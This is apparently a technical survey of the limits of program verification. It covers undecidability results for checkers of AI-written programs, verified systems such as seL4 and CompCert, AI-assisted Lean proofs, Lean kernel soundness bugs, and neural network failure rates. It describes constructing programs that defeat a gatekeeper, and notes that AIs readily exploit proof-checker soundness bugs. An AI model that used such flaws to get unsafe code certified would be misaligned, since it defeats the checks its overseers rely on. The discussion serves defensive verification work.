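An older theorem shows that undecidability can arise even without a programming language. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented a system's permissions as a table with a row for each user or process and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or process has over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command can check that certain rights are present, then add or delete rights and create or destroy rows and columns, but it cannot contain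 loops. The undecidable question is whether some sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

No algorithm can determine, for every set of commands, whether a given right can ever appear in an access table, because the table can imitate a Turing machine. Each square of the machine's tape becomes a user, who owns the user for the next square. The symbol on a square becomes a right that the user holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the user for the square the machine is reading. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that applies only when the right state and symbol are present. When the machine moves past the last square represented in the table, a command creates another user. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state.

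The proof depends on commands that perform several operations at once and on an unlimited supply of new users. If each command performs only one operation, the question becomes decidable. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrects an error in the analysis of that special case and another in a side argument, but the main theorem still holds.

Real permission systems can be much easier to analyse. In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, Sam creates the files Code and Data and lets Joe execute the first and read the second. Only a file's owner can grant rights to it, and no command transfers ownership. Anyone can tell from the commands that Joe will never be able to write to Data if Sam grants nothing more. Also in 1976, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose security an algorithm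 can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their theorem should not discourage people from verifying operating systems, who would just have to consider restricted or individual cases.

### What evidence can confirm

Both theorems concern a checker that always gives an answer. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers one that doesn't have to. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper may search forever for evidence, but it can accept only finite evidence that can be checked mechanically. Pérez-Acle asks which groups of programs such a gatekeeper could *confirm*, meaning that it eventually approves every program in the group and no others.

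A checker can confirm every violation of a prohibition by running the program until the forbidden action occurs. If that happens at step 5,000, anyone can verify it by running the program for 5,000 steps. But no checker can confirm the safety of every safe program. If one could, it would eventually confirm that the two-line program above is safe whenever M runs forever. Running M at the same time would reveal whenever M halts, so the two procedures together would solve the halting problem.

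Two other rules are harder to check, because a gatekeeper can't confirm compliance for every program that complies or violation for every program that doesn't. Under Pérez-Acle's confidentiality rule, a program receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must publish the same sequence of values in either case. His response rule requires a program to eventually answer every input. The proofs again build programs around a machine M.

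| Rule | Program that complies exactly when M never halts | Program that violates the rule exactly when M never halts |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Run M, then perform the action | Impossible, since running a program reveals any violation |
| Publish the same values for either secret bit | Run M, then publish the bit | If the bit is 0, publish 0. If it is 1, run M, then publish 0 |
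| Eventually answer every input | On input n, run M for n steps, and answer unless M has halted | Run M, then answer |

The confidentiality entry on the right is the least obvious. If M never halts, the program publishes 0 when the secret bit is 0 and nothing when it is 1, so it leaks the bit. But an observer who has seen nothing yet cannot tell whether the program will never publish anything or is just slow. This rule ignores timing, so a leak like KyberSlash, where the attacker measured running time, would not violate it.

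Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can confirm that a program belongs to a group defined by visible behaviour only if some finite record of events is enough to show it. Such a record can show that a program has deleted a file, but not that it never will or that it will eventually answer everyone. He advises rule writers to ask for visible acts where possible, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else.

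His best example is a program whose safety depends on an open problem:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, and so on without end:
    if n is not the sum of two primes, perform the forbidden action
```

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so this program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but in December 2026 mathematicians still had no proof. Pérez-Acle tested the program for up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed. For comparison, he tested a program that performs the action if it finds a square of one million or more, and it failed at step 1,001.

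A proof that the Goldbach program is safe may still be found. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of the conjecture in September. In this version, the two numbers being added can be any with an odd number of prime factors, such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2, rather than only primes. A version of the program that tests for this instead is now known to be safe.

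Any gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe ones, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given gatekeeper won't approve. The program searches for evidence that the gatekeeper would accept as proof of the program's safety, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the gatekeeper would approve an unsafe program, which it never does. So there is no such evidence, the search never ends, and the program is safe but never approved. The program is roughly as long as the gatekeeper's code. In four trials, the gatekeepers' rules took 64 to 409 characters and the rest of the program about 940.

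Anyone who trusts the gatekeeper can follow this argument and see that the missed program is safe. They can then add it to the approved list, but the longer list will miss another program of the same kind. Every gatekeeper misses at least one safe program, though a different gatekeeper could approve it.

### Finite computers

All of these questions are decidable in principle for a real computer, because a machine with m bits of memory must repeat one of its 2^m configurations within 2^m steps. But a machine with only 64 bits of memory could run for up to 2^64 steps before repeating a configuration, which would take about 585 years at a billion steps a second.

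Pérez-Acle proves that a checker cannot always reach the answer sooner by reading the code instead of running it. Suppose the rule covers only the first T steps of a program. An attacker can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, performs the forbidden action if the answer is "safe", and does nothing if the answer is "unsafe". If the checker answers early enough to leave time for the action, its answer is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend about T steps on this program, so it saves almost no time compared with running the program in a sandbox.

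In a small trial with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight checkers. Only the checker that simulated the program for the full limit answered correctly, and it did so every time. One that stopped halfway was always wrong, because the program performed the action just after the simulation ended.

Setting T to 2^m gives a program on which a correct checker needs about 2^m steps. The program's code is short, with a length roughly proportional to m, but Pérez-Acle does not show that the program can run in m bits of memory. The result therefore does not settle the point about finite memory, although it is often taken to. The bound applies to checkers that must be right about every program under a limit of 2^m steps, a larger group than the programs that fit in m bits. For programs that do fit in m bits, he proves that a checker that is right about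 all of them needs nearly m bits of memory itself.

Harrison and colleagues had been more cautious about how long deciding safety takes. If commands cannot create users or objects, the permission table has a fixed size and its safety is decidable. They proved that deciding safety in this case is as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, and wrote that it therefore "probably" requires exponential time.

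A perfect checker is possible in principle for programs with finite memory but, as far as anyone can tell, useless in the worst case. The worst case matters when an attacker chooses the program. The same theorem applies to a trained model that quickly labels code as safe or unsafe, so the model must either make mistakes or decline to answer about some programs.

### Five things the theorems allow

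The theorems leave several options open to a host who wants to run other people's programs. The Goldbach program illustrates the drawbacks of each.

**Proving a single program safe.** Someone may prove Goldbach's conjecture tomorrow. Harrison and colleagues compare proving a single program safe to proving that a programming language's grammar is unambiguous. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether some sentence has two readings, but people can write a grammar for Algol and prove that no sentence in it does.

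The proof has to match the program as written. Machiry gives a short C program meant to crash only if Fermat's Last Theorem fails for cubes. It reads three numbers, a, b and c, and crashes if a³ + b³ = c³, unless all three are zero. Mathematicians have proved the theorem, but it covers only positive numbers, so the program still crashes on 0, 1 and 1, even after someone corrects a mistake in the line that reads the numbers.

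**A host can reject some safe programs along with the unsafe ones.** The crudest way is to refuse every program whose text contains the forbidden action. The host then rejects the Goldbach program without needing to know whether the conjecture is true, but it also rejects harmless programs that contain the action in a line that never runs. Linux uses a far more refined version of this approach for eBPF, which runs small programs inside the operating system's core. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe.

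How many safe programs a test rejects depends on how crude the test is. Pérez-Acle applied the crudest test to every possible machine of a very simple kind. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. The same kind of test for confidentiality, which rejects any machine that publishes at all, admitted 35.3% at three states and 10.9% at five. A real verifier admits a much larger share of safe programs, but its users still have to rewrite those it cannot prove safe.

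**Restricting the language.** If every loop must state in advance how many times it will run, nobody can write the endless Goldbach search. A programmer can still write one that stops at 10^18, and that program is safe because people have already checked all the numbers up to there. Cohen gives a stricter example, a mail system that can only display files. It cannot spread a virus, since nothing in it can modify a program. Bounded loops guarantee that every run ends, so a checker can find out what a program does on any one input by running it, though this may take very long. Questions about all inputs can still be undecidable. Suppose a program reads a number n, runs another program M for n steps, and performs the forbidden action if M has halted. It contains only bounded loops, but it is safe on every input exactly if M never halts. A checker can therefore be both perfect and fast only for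 a language much weaker than one with bounded loops.

**Asking the author for a proof.** George Necula proposed this in the 1990s as *proof-carrying code*. The host states the rule, the author sends a program with a proof that it complies, and the host runs a simple proof checker. Checking a proof always finishes, even though the search for one can go on forever. The proof can be very short for a program that reads the ten items of an array in order: the counter starts at 0, goes up by one, and the loop ends when it reaches 10, so no read falls outside the array. The author of the Goldbach program has no proof to send. The author of the weaker version can use the proof that GPT-6 Astra found, which the proof checker Lean has already accepted.

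This arrangement gives the work of proving safety to the program's author, who, if honest, usually knows why the program is safe. A dishonest author gains nothing by sending a false proof, because the checker will reject it. Very long proofs are also manageable. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge released that proof as about 17 million lines of Lean.

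However, the host must write the rule carefully. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, and six checking programs accepted a proof of the misstated version. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0, and 3 and 3 counted as two primes that add up to 20. The same pair was a false solution for every one of the 999,998 even numbers tested except 6. All six checkers were correct to accept the proof, because it was valid for the statement as written.

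The host can enforce the rule while the Goldbach program runs, using a monitor that stops the program if it attempts the forbidden action. Nobody then needs to know whether the conjecture is true. Array bounds checks in a memory-safe language work this way, and they would have prevented the Heartbleed leak without anyone analysing OpenSSL.

A monitor may stop a program in the middle of its work, which for a server or an aircraft can be as bad as the violation it prevents. Monitors are also much better at enforcing prohibitions than other rules. A monitor observes only one run, so it cannot be used to determine what the program would have published if a secret had been different. It also cannot make a program eventually answer, though it can impose a deadline. The Ethereum network similarly limits the computation each transaction may use.

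### Random programs and hostile ones

A theorem about the worst case doesn't establish how often that case occurs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% performed the forbidden action. He then checked how many of these a short test run would miss.

| Length of test (steps) | Unsafe 24-instruction programs that passed |
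|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

With 64 steps, the test missed two programs in the whole collection, and with 128 or more it missed none. Half the unsafe programs of any given length performed the action within about six steps. Longer programs tended to take more steps, so no fixed number of steps would be enough to test programs of every length.

Tests for confidentiality, by contrast, wrongly reported a leak in 0.03% to 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on length, and running them for longer did not help. Every program that a 1,024-step test got wrong published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds. Stopping both runs at the same step left one sequence longer than the other, so the outputs looked different.

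Pérez-Acle concludes that undecidability rarely prevents a checker from working unless someone writes a program to defeat it. This is plausible, but the simulations support it less strongly than they appear to. His error counts exclude programs whose behaviour his methods could not settle, and those are the most likely to be hard. He also judged safety on a single fixed input, which provides little evidence about most real vulnerabilities because they appear only when an attacker sends an unusual input, as with Heartbleed. The simulations do show that programs which hide their behaviour behind long computations are rare among random ones, though attackers can write as many of them as they like.

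### Does undecidability make software insecure?

The argument is strongest where a system must run arbitrary code from strangers. A virus scanner, an app store and a web browser all receive programs from people who can study the defences and test against them. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review several undecidable problems, including detecting viruses, telling whether a program unpacks hidden code as it runs, matching a program against templates of known malware, and finding behaviour that waits for a trigger. No scanner can catch all malware without ever blocking a harmless program.

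Even for scanners, undecidability explains less of the insecurity than it seems to. Attackers do not need a program that contains a copy of the scanner when changing a value from 1234567 to 123456 is enough to evade it. Undecidability is a good reason to prefer sandboxes to scanners, because defenders can sandbox a program even when they cannot tell whether it is malicious. Break-ins then usually depend on ordinary defects in the sandbox.

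Researchers in language-theoretic security (LangSec) extend the argument to data. In their view, the inputs a program accepts form a language, and an attacker's crafted input is in effect a program that runs on the code that processes it. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argue that nobody can make a system secure in practice if its valid inputs are too complicated to recognise by simple means. They advise designers to keep input formats as simple as possible and check the whole input against a formal grammar before using any of it.

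Sassaman and colleagues use SQL, the language of database commands, as their example of a format that grew too powerful. Programmers often try to block malicious SQL with patterns that look for suspicious text, but such patterns cannot follow nested structures. Later a new clause, WITH RECURSIVE, made SQL capable of any computation. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that recognising valid SQL is now undecidable. This is a mistake, or at least loosely put, because databases still decide in a fraction of a second whether a command is well formed. Nobody can decide in general what the command will do, and *Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages*, a set of slides from the same school, correctly places the limit there, on judging the effects of inputs as powerful as programs. The remedy Sassaman and colleagues propose is sound either way. An application should define the small part of SQL that it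 needs and reject everything else.

Two programs can read the same input differently. A web certificate names the site it belongs to, and researchers made one that listed www.badguy.com, then two banks, then an asterisk. OpenSSL read only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for every site on the web. An algorithm can decide whether two simple grammars describe exactly the same language, but no algorithm can do this for more powerful grammars. This is a reason to keep formats simple, since engineers can then prove that two programs read them the same way.

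Many failures of input handling have nothing to do with undecidability. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) reviews a surge of exploits from the summer of 2020, some of them against networking code more than 20 years old. Heartbleed was also a failure to validate input. LangSec's advice would have prevented it, but so would following the published format, whose rules are simple and decidable.

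The argument does not hold for code that people write to be checked. The theorems guarantee that every checker will fail on some program, but a cooperative author has no reason to write that program. If the checker cannot verify a loop, the author can write a simpler one or add a proof that the loop is safe. The author's time and skill, and the quality of the specification, limit how far this can go.

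This also answers the commenter on Schneier's blog who cited Turing and Gödel against bug-hunting and recommended proof instead. The theorems give no general reason to prefer either method, since neither can work for every program. The methods do differ when the question is whether an individual program obeys a prohibition. Bug-hunting can confirm violations, but unless it covers every possible case, it can't show that there are none, as a proof can.

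## How far mathematical proof removes defects

A proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, including those an attacker would choose. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs, because each one only has to work for one program. Engineers have written such proofs for an operating-system kernel, compilers and distributed databases. Other people then searched these systems for defects, and almost all the defects they found were outside the parts that the proofs covered.

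### How a verified program is made

The best-documented example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe the kernel at three levels of detail. The first is an abstract specification, which states what each request to the kernel must do, but not how. The second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the team generated it from a prototype written in Haskell. The third is the kernel itself, which is 8,700 lines of C.

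The proof shows that each version *refines* the more abstract one above it, meaning that it does only what that version allows. Suppose the specification represents the threads waiting to run as a plain list, while the C code stores them as records joined by pointers. The engineers define the two as corresponding when following the pointers gives the same threads in the same order. They then prove that if the two correspond before a step of the C code, the specification has a matching step after which they still correspond. The two therefore correspond after any number of steps. The proof assumes nothing about what user programs do, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

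Most of the work goes into *invariants*, which are facts that stay true from one request to the next, for example that every backward pointer in a list leads to the right record. Klein and colleagues proved over 150 of them. Proving things about a list that the whole kernel shares takes a lot of effort, because the team has to show that no other code can damage it.

The proof checker Isabelle verifies every step of seL4's proof. In 2009, seL4's trusted computing base included Isabelle, the specification, the C compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of C startup code.

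### The price of a kernel without known defects

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected the proof of a second, similar kernel to take six person-years.

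Student projects and work on a version for other processors had uncovered 16 defects before the main work on proving the C code began. The proof uncovered another 144. The total of 160 defects in 8,700 lines is about 18 per thousand lines, which is ordinary by the handbook figures. The low number of defects after the proof is therefore hard to attribute to unusually careful programming.

The seL4 project reports that since 2009 nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, which is now about 10,000 lines long. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the project's own account, but a single functional correctness defect found in the verified code would refute it. For some configurations, a later proof also covers the machine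 code, so users of those configurations no longer have to trust the compiler.

The designers made the kernel easier to prove correct by limiting what it did. The verified version ran on a single processor, kept interrupts mostly switched off, and let programs outside the kernel decide how to allocate memory. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that such programs remain part of the trusted computing base, so moving these decisions out of the kernel moved some of the risk without removing it.

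### Six CPU-years against a compiler

Compilers are a good test of proof, because a faulty one can put a vulnerability into a correct program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. Any difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used free compilers. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point without warning.

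CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, treated the C expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although it is always true because the part in brackets is either 0 or 1. This bug and five others like it were in the front end, which had no proof. Two more arose because the specification of the PowerPC processor omitted the size limit on a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with too large a number, although the assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the error.

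The main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then spent about six CPU-years testing the early-2011 version without finding a case where it generated wrong code. They found no bugs in CompCert's middle stage, which optimizes programs, while 49 of the 79 bugs they found in GCC were in the equivalent stage. Csmith's test programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the tests provide no evidence about those features.

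Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, counts about 6,000 lines for the compiler and 32,000 for its proof of correctness.

### Where the bugs were in verified systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16. Each prototype keeps copies of data on several servers consistent, even when messages arrive late or servers crash. A proof covers the protocol that does this, but a thin *shim layer* of unverified code connects it to the network and the disk.

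| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries cause a tool to approve incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | A duplicated message can make a server carry out a request twice |
| Protocol | 0 | |

Many of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. Chapar was designed for a reliable network but sent updates by UDP, which can lose messages or deliver them twice, so a single lost packet could prevent a client from ever seeing an update. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the name of a record, much as in SQL injection.

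Fonseca and colleagues also examined known bugs in mature distributed systems without proofs and found many in the protocols. The zero in the table is therefore strong evidence that proof works. The bugs they found in the verified systems were in components that typically had only a few hundred lines, so testers knew where to concentrate. The team's testing kit, which ignores the verified code, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. But the researchers mostly studied the systems' source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere in the trusted computing base.

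Formally specifying a protocol achieves less than also verifying the code that implements it. Raft, the protocol Verdi uses, has a formal specification, but *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, which sells testing, describes bugs in programs that implement it.

### A compression library that AI wrote and proved

Early in 2026, Kim Morrison of the organisation that develops Lean had AI agents convert zlib, a C library that compresses data, into Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof checker. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Claude, a general-purpose model with no special training in proof, wrote a readable version, ran it against zlib's existing tests and then proved theorems about it. AI Engineer (2026) puts the work at about a week and the proof at 32,000 lines. In plain notation, the main theorem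 about the result, lean-zip, is:

```
if data is smaller than 1 GiB:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

The one-gibibyte limit was a by-product of how the AI built the proof. Later slides from Lean show a version that lets the caller choose the maximum size instead.

The theorem guarantees only that decompressing a file made by lean-zip's own compressor returns the original data. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it, and only the tests rule that out. The theorem also doesn't cover files made any other way, which are what an attacker would send.

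*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip in April 2026. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might give up on code it believed to be correct. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with extra checks for bad memory accesses, and wrote 48 files modelled on past attacks on zlib. It found no memory error in the verified code in 105,823,818 runs.

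It did find two bugs elsewhere. lean-zip's archive parser, about which no theorems had been proved, read a compressed file's size from the archive's header and requested that much memory without checking it against the file's real size, the same kind of mistake that caused Heartbleed. A 156-byte archive whose header listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop.

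The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. When n was at its maximum of 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and let the program read a whole file into them. An attacker could trigger this overflow through the same missing check in the archive parser, but it could affect any Lean program that let an outsider choose n.

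These results support memory-safe languages at least as much as they support proof. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, and the theorem about compressing and decompressing does not cover malformed files. The experiment is still good evidence for the approach as a whole, because a weekend's attack would probably have exposed more defects in a new C library of the same size.

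### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 a more fundamental part of Lean failed, the *kernel*, which is the small program that checks every step of every proof. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI's help, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced this to a bug and reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true. Every statement follows logically from "False", so the bug let an author prove any theorem, including that a dangerous program was safe. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used it to prove that 0 = 1.

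The kernel did not check one part of certain complicated type definitions. Lean's ordinary front end does check that part, so nobody writing proofs in the usual way could trigger the bug. An attacker had to write a *metaprogram*, code that runs inside Lean while it checks a project, and use it to pass a faulty definition directly to the kernel.

The developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, according to extracts from their account that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The release notes of Lean (2026) date the corrected version to the same day, 28 July. Brossard wrongly stated in an advisory on 2 August that no stable release had the fix.

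The usual protection against such bugs is to run the proof through a second, independently written checker. One such checker, nanoda, did not share the kernel's bug, but a week-old version accepted Kumar's proof because of an unrelated bug. Kumar thought this was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lean (2026) fixed another kernel bug on 22 July, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a flaw outside the kernel. A bug in a function that cuts up text made Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more such discoveries because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

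Bugs in proof checkers barely matter when the proof's author is honest. They matter more for proof-carrying code, where the host cannot assume that the author is honest. They also qualify a common argument for letting AI write proofs, which is that a checker removes the need to trust the AI. This is true only if the checker can withstand a very capable search for its mistakes. Running several up-to-date checkers helps, since a false proof then has to get past all of them.

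### How AI has changed the cost

Donaldson, who worked on formal methods for 12 years before turning to fuzzing, blames the limited use of formal methods mostly on problems of scale. The seL4 kernel has about 23 lines of proof for every line of C. Proofs are also hard to maintain. When the seL4 team added one feature, updating the proof took about a person-year. Critics predicted this difficulty in 1979, arguing that real programs keep changing and that a changed program is no easier to verify than the original.

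AI is well suited to finding proofs because a failed attempt wastes only computing time if the checker rejects it. Donaldson dates the big improvement in AI proof-finding to the models of late 2025. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code, a general programming tool, got better results when given whole lemmas than systems built specially for proof. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), researchers used Claude Code to prove part of the compiler CertiCoq correct without writing any of the proof themselves.

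Estimates of how much AI reduces the work of proof vary widely. According to the slides from Lean, Ilya Sergey used AI to verify a safety check in the programming language Move in 27 working days, with a proof of 39,000 lines. The estimate without AI was five to six months, so the work went four or five times faster. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that AI agents reduced the cost of verified security software by a factor of 20 to 40, though some defects remained despite the proofs. Both figures compare actual work with a guess at what the same work would have taken without AI.

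Some of these proofs now concern code in everyday use. Binder carries messages between apps and system services on more than three billion Android devices, so its driver constantly reads data that an attacker may control. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) reports a proof that the part of the Rust driver that decodes these messages never panics, whatever bytes it receives. A panic is how Rust stops after an error, and inside the kernel it could crash the phone.

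Klaus's team had asked Binder's maintainer which properties were worth proving. The maintainer named this one and another, that the driver cleans up exactly the objects it has created. The team has not yet proved the second property. The translation tool could not handle one feature of the driver, so the proof covers a slightly altered model. Automatic checks confirm that the model's memory layout matches the original's.

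In another project, the team rewrote Linux's parser for video-camera data in Rust. The C original had contained serious memory errors in 2008 and 2024. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes fuzzing both versions side by side until they agreed on all of 54,019 runs. But both turned out to have the same bug. They calculated a picture's size as bits per pixel × width × height ÷ 8, multiplying in 32-bit numbers. For a 16,384 by 8,192 picture with 32 bits per pixel, the product is exactly 2^32, which wraps around to 0, so the driver would record a size of zero instead of 512 megabytes. A proof that the Rust behaved like the C would not have exposed this mistake.

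During this work, the engineers asked an AI prover to prove a lemma that looked obviously true, and it found a counterexample. The finished part of the proof rules out the mistake behind the 2024 vulnerability, but the engineers have not finished proving that valid input never causes a panic.

The verified code is still tiny compared with the software people use. According to Klaus, Linux contains over 90,000 lines of Rust, about 0.2% of its code, which implies a total of around 45 million lines.

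| Code | Lines | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | about 6,000 | Compiled programs behave like their source |
| seL4 | about 10,000 | The kernel follows its full specification |
| Rust in Linux | over 90,000 | One part of Binder never panics |
| All of Linux | about 45 million | No overall proof |

At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying all of Linux would take about 57,000 person-years. If AI cut that fortyfold, it would take about 1,400, which a large company could afford. These estimates are optimistic because seL4, unlike Linux, was written to be easy to prove. A browser would also be hard to verify, because it has a lot of code (the Firefox that Shin and colleagues studied had over two million lines) and no settled specification to prove that code against.

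### Rules that nobody wrote down

Even if proofs took less effort, people would still have to decide what to prove. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, imagines a database of medical records that only doctors with US citizenship may see. The program also lets nurse practitioners with US citizenship see them, and the rule is not written down in the program. A tool that examines the code cannot determine whether this is a mistake or the hospital's policy, so someone at the hospital has to decide.

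Saxe also objects that proofs depend on assumptions. Suppose engineers prove that a program can process any "safe" data without revealing secrets, and another program passes it data downloaded from trusted websites. If an attacker takes over one of those sites, the data may no longer be safe, and the guarantee no longer applies even though the proof is still correct.

Proof can partly address this problem. Anyone trying to verify the two programs together would be unable to prove that the downloaded data is safe, so they would have to add that as an assumption. De Moura argues that proof is useful partly because it forces people to state such assumptions. An engineer in a hurry can still add the assumption without justifying it, but a reviewer can then see it. De Moura accepts that a formal specification does not settle who should decide what "correct" means, and claims only that it lets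 others inspect the decision.

Some systems are harder to cover with a proof because they belong to several organisations that don't share their code. In April 2026 an attacker took $292 million from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO. According to Runtime Verification's *Correctness Is Not Optional*, every audited component on the blockchain worked as specified. The attacker had compromised an outside service that confirmed messages, which then signed a forged message. A proof that the blockchain code met its specification would not have prevented the theft. According to Saxe, a computer worm could also spread without exploiting a bug, by persuading people to give it their passwords.

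These are good objections to the claim that proof will make computers secure, but weaker objections to using proof. Many valuable properties can be specified without knowing what a program is for. An engineer can require that a hospital's software never reads outside an array without understanding the hospital's policy, and the proof about Binder covers a property of this kind. Saxe calls memory errors the easy bugs and expects AI to find and fix them with little human help. He still wants engineers to fix as many bugs as possible, starting where each dollar prevents the most harm.

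For rules specific to one program, a proof's value depends largely on how much simpler the specification is than the code. Klein and colleagues accepted the objection that a proof only shows that a program has the same bugs as its specification, but replied that seL4's specification was a third the size of the C code when both were written in the same notation, and easier to reason about. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. This works well for compression but much less well for a hospital's rules, where writing the specification is the hard part.

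Donaldson's current project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models. The specification is unusually clear because a model's weights determine exactly what the software should calculate. But proving the software correct would not show that the model's answers are safe.

Mathematical proof removes defects. It uncovered 144 in seL4, which have since been removed, and nobody has reported new ones in the verified code. Proof also shifts trust onto specifications, interfaces and checkers, which is usually an improvement because they are smaller and people can test them more thoroughly. If nobody knows or agrees what a program should do, someone has to decide before proof can help.

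## Failure rates in trained neural networks

A trained network has no defect density, because it has no lines of code to count. Testers can instead count how often it gives a bad result. If its inputs come from some distribution D, the *failure rate* is

```
r = probability that the network fails on an input drawn from D
```

A network that misreads about three in every 1,000 ordinary photographs has a failure rate of 0.3% on ordinary photographs.

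### No list of bugs

Engineers also measure the failure rates of ordinary software, which they can trace to defects. Brady and colleagues described each bug by the fraction of random tests it makes fail. If bugs seldom make the same test fail, the program's failure rate is roughly the sum of these fractions. Repairing one bug cleanly removes its fraction and leaves the others unchanged. Nobody knows how to split up a large network's failure rate in this way. A thousand misread photographs might come from one fault or many. Each weight also contributes to many answers, so training the network to read one photograph correctly can change how it reads others.

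Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem simple enough to show the difficulty exactly. A network receives a point in 500 dimensions and has to decide whether it lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one around it, of radius 1.3. One of their networks always draws its boundary as an ellipsoid:

```
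α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1
```

The z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and training sets the α's. The network classifies every point correctly exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, this network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, yet most of its α's were outside the range. (Gilmer and colleagues give 325 wrong values in one place and 394 in another.)

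The wrong values don't cause errors on a typical point. Each squared coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the α's, and the values that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can pick a point that lies mostly along one axis with an α above 1, so that the low values don't offset the high one and the network misclassifies the point.

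Gilmer and colleagues also trained the network from starting settings that produced no errors. Its average score improved, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial inputs again. These errors were so rare that they hardly affected the average.

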